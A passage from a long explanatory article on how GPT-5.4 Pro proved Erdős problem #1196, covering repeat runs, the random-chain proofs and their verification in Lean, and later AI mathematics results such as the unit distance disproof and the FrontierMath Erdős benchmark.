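| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

The eight runs that claimed a proof took about 55 minutes on average, and all were faster than Price's. In the other two, the model only rated the conjecture as plausible, and its answers were the longest of the ten. Leech didn't know why run 8 had stopped after two minutes and thought it might have malfunctioned.

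Tao based his account of the runs on a quick reading, and nobody on the forum reported checking all eight proofs line by line. But Alexeev and colleagues later called several of them proofs of the theorem and used a construction from them in the paper. Several runs also reached the sharper inequality with no error term, which people on the forum had derived while working on the original proof.

Nearly all the runs used a random chain, often under the name "Lubell method", after Lubell's proof of the LYM inequality. None of them highlighted the von Mangoldt chain or mentioned flows. Runs 4 and 7 instead used the construction that gives each prime a list of random numbers, which leads to the same moves without starting from the von Mangoldt function. Some of the other proofs use a variation in which the chain never jumps over the primes, but the probability of visiting a number depends on its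 factorisation in a less regular way.

The repeat runs partly answer Tao's question about where the idea came from. The model usually started by looking for a random chain, and it could get from there to a proof in more than one way. Only Price's run used the von Mangoldt function explicitly, and the repeat runs don't explain why.

The different methods are also evidence that the model hadn't copied the published solution. People were already discussing the proof online, and Arb had asked the model not to search the internet, which is a weaker safeguard than turning off access. If the model had found the discussion, it would probably have used the von Mangoldt chain by name.

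One commenter argued that a model was unlikely to find a completely new approach by luck, because there are too many possibilities to try. The repeat runs on #1196 support this. Price did not need thousands of attempts to get a proof, and most people who gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in April would probably have gotten one too.

If every run has the same chance of success, eight successes in ten runs are consistent with a success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. That rate also applies only to this problem. In January, Tao had estimated that AI tools solved one or two per cent of the Erdős problems people gave them. #1196 attracted attention because a model could solve it, and ten more runs on the same problem can't correct for that selection.

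Epoch AI's later benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, deals with this by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting the result for each one. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, according to the results page.

### Checking and rewriting the proof

The proof Price received was correct, but Lichtman told Scientific American it was so poorly written that an expert had to sift through it. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it, and others on the forum connected it with earlier work.

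People used AI for much of this work too. One commenter had Gemini compare the proofs from Arb's runs with the existing literature on random prime factorisations. Alexeev and colleagues used ChatGPT to search for references, proofread the paper, run numerical tests and write code for some of the pictures. Five of the paper's remarks came from ChatGPT's suggestions, and the authors discarded several other suggestions. They still had to decide which results belonged together and what to call the new objects.

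A computer then checked the proof. The Decoder reported in April that formal verification was under way, and Math Inc.'s system Gauss later produced a complete proof in Lean. Gauss formalised a version of the paper's argument, so the check confirms the theorem and the method, but not every sentence of the text that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote.

Matching the Lean statement to the original question was easier than it had been for #124 and #728. The conjecture is a single inequality about a precisely defined kind of set, and specialists had agreed for decades on what it meant.

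### Generation, verification and digestion

When Alexeev and colleagues announced the paper, Tao divided solving a problem into proof generation, proof verification and proof digestion. Digesting a proof means turning it into a coherent explanation that connects it with earlier work and shows where it might lead. He wrote that AI tools had made the first two steps extremely fast for #1196, but that digestion was slower and still needed "expert human attention".

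Generating the proof and checking it by hand took a few hours, but the paper had taken three weeks and was still unfinished when Tao announced it. The authors had Lean proofs for two of its six main theorems and planned to formalise more before submitting it to a journal.

GPT-5.4 Pro's text proved one conjecture. Digesting it also gave mathematicians the idea of a random chain with a suitable weight, which is easier to apply to other problems. According to Tao, the reasons for using this idea became much clearer in retrospect. People supplied most of this explanation, though the repeat runs show that the model could also describe its method in terms of random chains.

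Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians, develops the same distinction. He writes that AI and automatic translation into languages like Lean have sped up both the generation and the verification of proofs, but that AI tools have a "decidedly mixed record" at explaining them. One difficulty is that good exposition is a "fuzzier" goal than correctness, so it is harder to train a model for. He expects the tools to improve considerably. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), the essay also covers the later stages of publication and "canonicalization", in which a result takes the settled form that later generations learn.

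The forum for #1196 has a small example of how exposition can go wrong. After the paper came out, a reader asked ChatGPT to draw a poster explaining the result. Another reader checked the poster with GPT-5.5 Thinking and found that it misdescribed the moves of both the downward and the upward chain. The first reader posted a corrected version, but it gave the probability of meeting a primitive set as at most 1 + o(1), and someone pointed out that a probability can't be more than 1.

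## What has the method given beyond this problem?

Within three weeks of Price's prompt, the method had settled three more open conjectures and produced shorter proofs of two known theorems. All five results concern primitive sets or chains of divisors. Tao made a broader claim in April, writing in a comment quoted by The Decoder that the link to Markov processes would be a contribution that "goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". So far, the evidence for this is a new random process that reproduces weaker forms of several classical theorems about prime factors.

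### The other theorems in the paper

Alexeev and colleagues prove all five results by choosing random paths to suit the problem, usually with a small variation on the von Mangoldt chain. Models contributed to some of the first proofs much more than to others:

| Result | Status before the paper | AI's part in the first proof |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős primitive set conjecture (#164) | Theorem (Lichtman, 2022) | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted, using a chain and key inequalities that people suggested |
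| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Divisibility chains (#1217) | Open | An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced it |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | Theorem (2004) | None listed |

Erdős #164 is the statement that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes, whose sum is 1.6366. Lichtman's proof of it was the main part of a 21-page paper and ended with a close numerical comparison. The new proof takes about two pages once a few inequalities are established, and doesn't need that comparison.

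The proof runs paths upwards from the primes. Each prime p starts with a mass of 1/(p log p), so the total is about 1.6366. If the mass passing through every larger number equals that number's weight, the theorem follows, because no path meets a primitive set twice.

The von Mangoldt chain almost provides such paths, but it can skip the primes. From 8, it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the move to 1 skips the prime 2. Alexeev and colleagues redirect that move to 2, so the new chain moves from 8 to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3. This increases the mass arriving at each prime, and that mass must not exceed the prime's weight. At 2, the original chain brings in at most two thirds of the weight and the redirected paths add about 16%, so the total stays below the weight.

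The odd Banks–Martin conjecture generalises this result for odd numbers. It concerns numbers with at least k prime factors, all from any given collection of odd primes. The conjecture is that no primitive set of these numbers has a larger Erdős sum than the set of those with exactly k prime factors. For k = 1, this means that the primes in the collection have the largest sum.

The original version fails when 2 is allowed, because the Erdős sums of the numbers with exactly k prime factors then approach 1 from below. For large k, the numbers with k + 1 prime factors therefore have a larger sum than those with k.

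To prove the odd version, Alexeev and colleagues use a chain that removes one prime at a time, so it can't skip the numbers with exactly k prime factors. They multiply the usual score for removing p by p/(p − 2), which is 3 for p = 3 and close to 1 for large primes. Because p/(p − 2) is undefined at p = 2, the construction only works for odd primes.

The result also gives another proof of #1196. The proof groups the members of a primitive set of large numbers by how many times 2 divides them. The odd members have an Erdős sum of at most about 1/2, the members that are twice an odd number add at most about 1/4, the next group adds at most about 1/8, and so on, for a total of at most about 1.

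Problem #1217 is about finding long chains of divisors in a set. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large x, the members of a set A up to x have an Erdős sum of about Δ log log x, where Δ is positive. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that A then contains an infinite chain, each number dividing the next, with at least about Δ log log x members up to x for arbitrarily large x. They assumed more about A than the new theorem requires.

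The proof runs the von Mangoldt chain upwards from 1, so that it visits each large n with probability close to 1/(n log n). On average, a path then visits about Δ log log x members of A up to x, so at least one path visits at least the average number. The members of A on that path form a chain of divisors.

This gives a suitable finite chain for each x, but chains for different x might have nothing in common. Alexeev and colleagues also bound the average of the squared number of visits, which ensures that the average number of visits doesn't come from a few exceptional paths, so a single infinite path works for arbitrarily large x.

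The Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality uses the simpler weight 1/n and bounds the total weight of the members of a primitive set between y/x and y. That total is at most a constant times log x/√(log log x), while all the whole numbers in the range have a total weight of about log x. The bound is therefore a shrinking share of the whole as x grows.

This proof uses a chain that multiplies by randomly chosen powers of primes up to x, and it doesn't need the von Mangoldt function. If a number is a product of k such powers of different primes, a path can reach it by multiplying by them in any of k! orders. Counting these orders shows that paths visit the number often enough.

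The five results are closely related, so they don't show that the method works on problems very different from #1196. Lichtman had proposed the odd Banks–Martin conjecture and asked whether 2 was Erdős-strong. He told Scientific American that he had felt since graduate school that these problems were "kind of clustered together", and that the new method confirmed it.

### A full example: 2 is Erdős-strong

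The claim that 2 is Erdős-strong means that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than the set {2}, whose sum is 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721.

If you group the members of a primitive set by smallest prime factor, the sum of 1/(n log n) over each group is at most 1/(p log p), where p is the group's prime. Lichtman had already proved this for odd p, so the case p = 2 completes another proof of #164.

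The proof starts by halving every number. Let A be a primitive set of even numbers, and let B be the set of their halves, which is also primitive. If a = 2n, then

1/(a log a) = ½ × 1/(n log 2n).

So it is enough to show that the weights w(n) = 1/(n log 2n) of the members of B add up to at most w(1) = 1/log 2.

The next step is to check that w is sub-invariant for the von Mangoldt chain, meaning that no number receives more mass from its multiples than its own weight. After multiplying both sides by n, the condition is

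the sum over q of Λ(q)/(q log(nq) log(2nq)) ≤ 1/log(2n).

The two logarithms in the denominator differ by log 2, which makes it possible to separate them:

1/(log(nq) log(2nq)) = (1/log 2) × [1/log(nq) − 1/log(2nq)].

Since 1/log a is the integral of a⁻ʳ from r = 0 to infinity, the right side equals

∫₀^∞ (nq)⁻ʳ × (1 − 2⁻ʳ)/log 2 dr.

Summing over q now produces S(r), the sum of Λ(q)/q¹⁺ʳ, which is at most log 2/(2ʳ − 1). This is the stronger of the two bounds on S in the proof of #1196. The left side of the condition is therefore at most

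∫₀^∞ n⁻ʳ × [log 2/(2ʳ − 1)] × [(1 − 2⁻ʳ)/log 2] dr.

The two brackets multiply to exactly 2⁻ʳ, leaving the integral of (2n)⁻ʳ, which is 1/log(2n). The simpler bound S(r) ≤ 1/r would be enough for #1196, but here it would give slightly more than 1/log(2n).

We can now reverse the chain and start a mass of 1/log 2 at the number 1. From n, a path moves up to nq with probability

[w(nq)/w(n)] × [Λ(q)/log(nq)].

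Sub-invariance means that these probabilities add up to at most 1. If they add up to less, the path stops at n with the remaining probability.

Each n above 1 receives mass from its divisors n/q. If the mass at each of these divisors equals its weight, n receives w(n) times the sum of Λ(q)/log n. That sum is 1, so n receives w(n). By induction from 1, the mass at every number equals its weight.

For example, the paths visit 2 with probability w(2)/w(1) = 1/4 and 4 with probability 1/12. Half the visits to 4 come directly from 1 and the other half through 2.

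Each path meets B at most once, so the weights of B's members add up to at most the starting mass, 1/log 2. Halving this gives f(A) ≤ 1/(2 log 2), as required.

Alexeev checked this proof in Lean, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to write the formal version. The same file contains two proofs of #164, one starting from the primes and the other using Erdős-strong primes.

### The zeta process

Tao's claim about the anatomy of integers depends more on the construction from the repeat runs, which Alexeev and colleagues call the *zeta process*. This construction gives each prime an endless list of random numbers.

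You can think of the random numbers as the times at which clocks stop. Each prime p has a sequence of clocks, and each clock is still running at time s with probability p⁻ˢ. The exponent of p in a random whole number Z(s) is the number of running clocks before the first stopped one.

For example, suppose the number at time 1.1 is 60 = 2² × 3 × 5. It depends on four running clocks, which stop at these times:

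| Clock | Stops at | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clock for 5 | 1.2 | 60 | 12 |
| Second clock for 2 | 1.3 | 12 | 6 |
| First clock for 3 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| First clock for 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |

At any fixed time s > 1, Z(s) follows the zeta distribution, so it equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ). When s is near 1, Z(s) is usually very large, with a logarithm of around 1/(s − 1), and it only loses factors as s increases.

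The clocks are exponential, so however long a clock for p has been running, its chance of stopping in the next very short time ds is log p × ds. A number n depends on one running clock for each of its prime factors, counting repeats. The logarithms of these factors add up to log n, so the chance that n changes in that time is log n × ds. When it changes, it moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, as in the von Mangoldt chain.

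This also explains the formula for ν, the weight that balances exactly under that chain. If the process visits n > 1, it leaves n exactly once. The chance that it leaves during a short time ds is the chance of being at n multiplied by log n × ds. Adding this up over all times after 1 gives the probability of ever visiting n:

∫₁^∞ log n/(ζ(s)nˢ) ds = ν(n).

Since the process can meet a primitive set at most once, this is another route to the inequality for ν that implies #1196.

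The existing anatomy of integers describes the prime factors of a fixed large number. When Alexeev and colleagues announced the paper, Tao suggested that the zeta process might lead to a "developmental anatomy of integers". In this picture, a number's prime factors are like organs that it gains or loses over time. The members of a primitive set are stages of development, and a number can pass through at most one of them as it develops.

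### Classical theorems in a weaker form

A commenter on Bloom's page for #1196 tested the zeta process on classical results about prime factors. The easiest to derive is the Hardy–Ramanujan law, that a typical large number n has about log log n prime factors. Near time 1, the process loses factors at a rate of about 1/(s − 1), because that is the average size of log Z(s). The losses from time s onwards add up to about log(1/(s − 1)), which is about log log Z(s).

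Billingsley's theorem describes the relative sizes of these prime factors. When the process moves from a large n to n/q, log q/log n is close to uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, by Mertens' estimate.

You can think of log n as the length of a stick. The process breaks off a random fraction of the stick, then a random fraction of what is left, and so on. Billingsley's theorem is that the logarithms of a typical large number's prime factors have the same relative sizes as these pieces. The process occasionally removes a prime power in one step, but this becomes negligible near time 1.

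A similar argument gives Dickman's theorem on the share of large numbers n with no prime factor above n^(1/u). For u = 2, the share with no prime factor above √n tends to 1 − log 2, or about 31%.

All three derivations are sketches, and they define a typical number differently from the usual theorems. Normally you choose a number at random from 1 to N and let N grow. In the zeta process, you instead choose each n with probability proportional to 1/nˢ, which gives smaller numbers more weight, and let s approach 1.

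The commenter noted that a standard theorem converts the results to averages in which each number n up to N has weight 1/n. Equal weights would take a more complicated argument. The commenter also expected the process to explain the Erdős–Kac theorem, in which the number of prime factors follows a bell curve, but hadn't worked out the details.

None of these theorems is new, and Billingsley's already had several proofs. The sketches support Tao's claim of a real connection between Markov processes and the anatomy of integers, because the same random process accounts for several of the field's main results. A new theorem about the prime factors of typical numbers would be stronger evidence, but none of the applications so far provides one.

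### Uses on other problems

Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 Pro and similar methods to solve #858, which relaxes the definition of a primitive set. A member a can divide another member b unless every prime factor of b/a is larger than a. For example, 6 and 12 can both belong to the set because 12/6 = 2, but 6 and 42 can't because 42/6 = 7.

Chojecki found that the largest possible sum of 1/n over such a set of numbers up to N is about 0.618 × log N. For ordinary primitive sets, the largest sum is a share of log N that shrinks to zero as N grows.

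On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, Chojecki described its solution as the "cleanest application" of the ideas from #1196. The solution took more guidance than Price's proof, because one prompt wasn't enough and Chojecki had to go back and forth between several instances of the model.

The method also works for objects other than whole numbers. Will Sawin found versions of the results for polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, which is a finite number system. These polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible ones, which play the role of primes. Ofir Gorodetsky did the same for permutations. A permutation splits into cycles, and one permutation comes below another if you can get it by deleting cycles and relabelling the rest. Alexeev and colleagues mention both extensions but don't develop them in detail.

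For whole numbers, the method gives lower limits than 1 for some restricted primitive sets:

- If every member is odd, the limit is 1/2.
- If no member is divisible by 2 or 3, it is 1/3.
- If every member is a multiple of d, it is 1/d.

A suggestion by GPT led to these refinements. A commenter on Bloom's page has proposed exact limits for more complicated families of numbers, but asked for help with one step of the argument.

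Apart from these examples, no later papers seem to use the method as of early December 2026. The paper had been out for only seven months by then, so this is weak evidence about the method's eventual value. In April, Tao told Scientific American that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance" of the discovery. He wrote in May that the developmental view seemed worth studying further, but according to Quanta Magazine, he had stepped away from the Erdős problem community by August.

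### Where the method falls short

The most common technical problem is that the von Mangoldt chain can jump over a primitive set, which may also limit the precision of the theorem on #1196. Alexeev and colleagues had to modify the chain in different ways to prove #164 and the odd Banks–Martin conjecture.

The method also fails to recover the best known form of an older theorem. Felix Behrend proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/n over the members of a primitive set up to x is at most a constant times log x/√(log log x). Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi later showed that for large x the best possible constant is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The random paths give a bound of the right form, but Alexeev and colleagues couldn't get that constant from them.

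The method is harder to adapt to Problem #143 because the problem allows numbers that aren't whole. It concerns sets of real numbers, all at least 2, in which no member is less than 1 away from a whole-number multiple of another. A set of whole numbers meets this condition exactly when it is primitive. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over any such set must still be finite.

The random paths rely on the fact that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. Being close to a multiple doesn't carry over this way. For example, 20.9 is within 1 of 2 × 10, and 104.5 is exactly 5 × 20.9 but 4.5 away from the nearest multiple of 10. A path from 104.5 to 20.9 to 10 could therefore meet an allowed set twice, at 104.5 and at 10. Alexeev and colleagues see no obvious replacement for divisibility that would avoid this problem.

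The best recent progress on #143 came from a different method, more than a year before Price's prompt. In *Erdős's integer dilation approximation problem and GCD graphs* (2025), Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman proved that the sum of 1/x over the members up to N, divided by log N, tends to zero as N grows. They used GCD graphs, which Koukoulopoulos and Maynard had introduced to study how well fractions can approximate real numbers. It is still not known whether the sum of 1/(x log x) is always finite.

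## How does #1196 compare with the AI solutions that followed?

Later AI solutions soon overtook #1196 in fame, difficulty and influence. On 20 May 2026, five weeks after Price's prompt, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which far more mathematicians had worked on. The company announced solutions to three more Erdős problems on 1 August and released hundreds of other results in October. The main remaining difference is that Price used a model sold to the public, and others could read the whole conversation and repeat the experiment.

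### The unit distance problem

Problem #90 asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. With four points, the most is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős raised the question in 1946 and conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, as n^(1 + o(1)). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, with n as large as you like, that have at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs for a fixed ε above 0.

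Specialists had tried much harder to solve the unit distance problem than #1196, on which only four people had published directly relevant results. Nine mathematicians explain and assess the disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon of Princeton believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry and many people in other fields had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), had stood since 1984.

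Bloom suspects that most of this effort went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős always believed it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try disproving it. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, also mentions evidence for the conjecture, a 2025 theorem that the number of pairs is at most about n log₂ n for typical alternative ways of measuring distance in the plane. The shared belief that Erdős was right had narrowed the search on #90, as assuming the usual first step had on #1196.

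Bloom had put #90 on a list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April, three days after Price's prompt. AI had by then solved several much easier problems, and Bloom wanted to correct people who had concluded from this that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within five weeks.

### How far the disproof left known methods

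Erdős's own arrangement uses the points with whole-number coordinates. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so they give each point more neighbors at the chosen distance. But using them requires a larger grid, and the number of these neighbors grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

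The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. OpenAI's model replaced them with larger number systems. You can draw each number in such a system as a point in the plane in f different ways, where f increases with the size of the system. The model used systems in which a number at distance 1 from the origin in one drawing is at distance 1 in all of them.

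The construction takes numbers that stay within a fixed distance of a chosen centre in every drawing. As f increases, both the number of points and the average number of partners at distance 1 grow exponentially. The average number of partners is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, which contradicts the conjecture. Keeping one of the f drawings gives an arrangement in the ordinary plane.

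Larger number systems can become too sparse for this to work. The model avoided the problem by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of ever larger systems whose sparseness stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist.

The gain over Erdős's grid is tiny, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version by Alon and colleagues. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) is one of the follow-up papers.

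Most of the ingredients of the construction already existed. Mathematicians had used class field towers to construct codes and sphere packings, and the new step was to let the size of the number system grow without limit in this problem. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. The proof of #1196 builds on earlier work in much the same way, keeping the outline of Erdős's 1935 argument but changing the chain.

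Gowers suggests comparing proofs by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct them. For #90, the hints might include looking for a counterexample and trying number systems of increasing size. He guesses the full list would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances.

#1196 would probably need few hints too, since the idea of a random chain leads fairly directly to the von Mangoldt function.

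But an expert would need much deeper background for #90. Bloom lists four things that one good mathematician would have had to do:

- spend significant time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove it
- believe that other number systems were worth exploring
- know enough class field theory to see that existing results would finish the argument

As with #1196, the model produced the mathematics in one run and people then simplified it. The model had used many primes and had to control them all at once. Will Sawin noticed that the construction could use the factors of a single prime number instead. Alon and colleagues call the original argument's handling of many primes "unnecessarily subtle".

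### What others built on it

When Gowers first heard about the result, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom also observes that the construction lacks the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed. #1196 has the advantage here because it is a proof and its method explains why the limit is 1.

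Even so, #90 has had more influence outside its original subject. By 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from it. In one, Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

That conjecture compares the number of different sums a + b from a finite set with the number of different products ab. The numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the first n powers of 2. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for any finite set, at least one of the two counts is close to the square of the set's size. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than that. The version for whole numbers is still open.

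The blog Computational Complexity (2026) joked that one follow-up paper had used "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking". Two of the other follow-up papers are about theoretical computer science, including one on how long it takes to find the furthest pair in a set of points. Applications of the #1196 method have mostly stayed close to primitive sets, and many came from people who wrote the #1196 paper or discussed it on Bloom's site.

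Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a person had submitted it, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." The proof of #1196 was five weeks old at the time, so his comparison included it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also ranks the disproof above #1196, since it describes all earlier AI results as falling short of a top journal.

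### Results from July and August

Problem #119 may be the closest parallel to #1196, but the evidence is more limited. It concerns an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. Mₙ is the largest possible product of the distances from a point on the circle to the first n points of the sequence. Erdős asked three questions about how large Mₙ must become.

Gerold Wagner proved in 1980 that Mₙ can't stay bounded. József Beck proved in 1991 that, for some constant c > 0, the largest of M₁, …, M_N is more than N^c. Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements includes both results and lists Beck's *Annals* paper as 43 pages long.

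Erdős's third question is whether the average of M₁, …, Mₙ must also exceed n^c for all large n. A positive answer would strengthen Beck's theorem, because the largest value is at least the average. *Open-access mathematical research insights*, which copies entries from Bloom's site, still listed the question as apparently open in January 2026.

In July, users on X credited GPT-5.6 with a one-page proof of a stronger result than Beck's, and reported that Lichtman and Bloom had likened it to #1196. Such a short proof of something that had taken specialists 43 pages would justify the comparison, but social media posts are weak evidence, especially of a method's originality.

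The August results are better documented. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced ten results on problems where, according to the company, the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. They include solutions to three Erdős problems:

- **#183** concerns colouring the lines between every pair of points in a set. With two colours, six points are enough to force a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.
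- **#146 and #180** concern how many edges a network can have before it must contain one of a given collection of smaller networks.

OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of its Sol model. People then used the same model to prepare the papers, and it also wrote Lean proofs.

Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Lichtman had consulted about #1196, said the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each one (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). His remark doesn't include the number of problems tried, so we can't calculate a success rate.

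Adamczewski and Bloom name #90, #146 and #183, but not #1196, as the most notable AI solutions up to August, and call the three "a watershed moment". They chose them because all three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers and partial results.

### Why so many AI results are Erdős problems

Erdős problems mostly belong to fields that suit language models. They also vary widely in difficulty, which Quanta Magazine considers useful for testing a technology with uneven abilities. A model can start with forgotten questions and move on to famous ones. #1196 came between the minor problems that AI solved in January and the unit distance problem.

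Much of the preparation also took place on Bloom's website, which gathered Erdős's scattered questions and gave the ambiguous ones a sensible wording. Lichtman told Quanta that AI companies realised a single public collection "could effectively be a benchmark". In August 2025 Bloom added comments to the site, so amateurs could post solutions where experts would see them.

The same features make it easy to overestimate a model based on one success. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

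### A test with a fixed list

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September to try to measure success more fairly. Bloom chose problems that were open in August and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, within the $300 limit. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

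Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test to avoid five faults of one-off announcements, and #1196 has some of them:

| Fault | How it applies to #1196 |
|---|---|
| Nobody reports the failures | The proof says nothing about problems on which the same model failed |
| The cost is unclear | The running time is public, but not the computing cost |
| People may have guided the model | The prompt is public and contains no mathematical hints |
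| The answer may already be in print | Specialists knew of no earlier proof |
| Models don't get the same test | Other models' attempts came after the proof was public |

A fixed list deals with most of these faults, and choosing open problems leaves no complete solution to copy. Neither guarantees that a solution will contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

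Of the five models tested at launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Those four included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than GPT-5.4 Pro, which had apparently proved #1196 in eight of ten repeat runs. This suggests #1196 was easier than most problems on Bloom's list. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.4 Pro didn't have to write its proof in Lean.

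Under that requirement, a model could find an argument like the disproof of #90 and still fail the test. The disproof is 18 pages long, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Counting these, the model solved five of the conjectures at least once:

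| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| #74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is very close to needing only two? | No, if they are close enough | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | Does the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from n numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
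| #548 | Does a network with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | Can the limit on edges in #146-type problems grow like n to any fractional power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The official run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The four proofs of #126 used three distinct arguments, just as the repeat runs on #1196 reached the same theorem in different ways.

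Among the later AI solutions, the proof of #548 most resembles #1196. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For k = 3, this means that a network with more than n/2 edges must have two edges that meet at a point. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but not the full conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra's proof lists the points in every possible order. For each order, it counts the later points that share an edge with the first one. If the network has n points and m edges, the total is 2m × (n − 1)!, because each edge is counted from both ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders. Induction shows that if the network doesn't contain some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture.

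Lubell's proof of the LYM inequality, the model for the random chains in #1196, also averages over all orders. Adamczewski and Bloom call the new proof "surprisingly short and elegant", so #1196 is no longer the only case in which AI found a compact proof of a conjecture that specialists had studied for decades.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's results page. This figure includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with the 3% score. Many of the solutions came from a large set of results that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

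### One prompt became ordinary

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems from many areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to about 6% of them, or 63% of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

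According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A proof from one prompt in 80 minutes was remarkable in April but routine for OpenAI's best model six months later. The release also included a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

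The October results are harder for outsiders to examine than #1196. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. The model was also unreleased, like those behind #90 and the August results, so outsiders couldn't immediately repeat the experiments. Arb Research could run GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196 ten times because that model was already on sale.

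Amateurs also led the work until the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from companies with stronger internal ones.

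## Did the case change mathematicians' views of AI?

Many mathematicians rated #1196 above earlier AI solutions, but there is little evidence that it changed their overall opinion of AI. Some had already changed their minds by March 2026, and the unit distance disproof overshadowed #1196 five weeks after Price's prompt. Most of the evidence is quotations and forum posts. No one seems to have surveyed mathematicians both before and after the proof.

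### What Nature reported

Castelvecchi's feature in *Nature* is the fullest record of opinion from the weeks after the proof. It appeared in the 21 May issue, a day after OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof, and doesn't mention that result.

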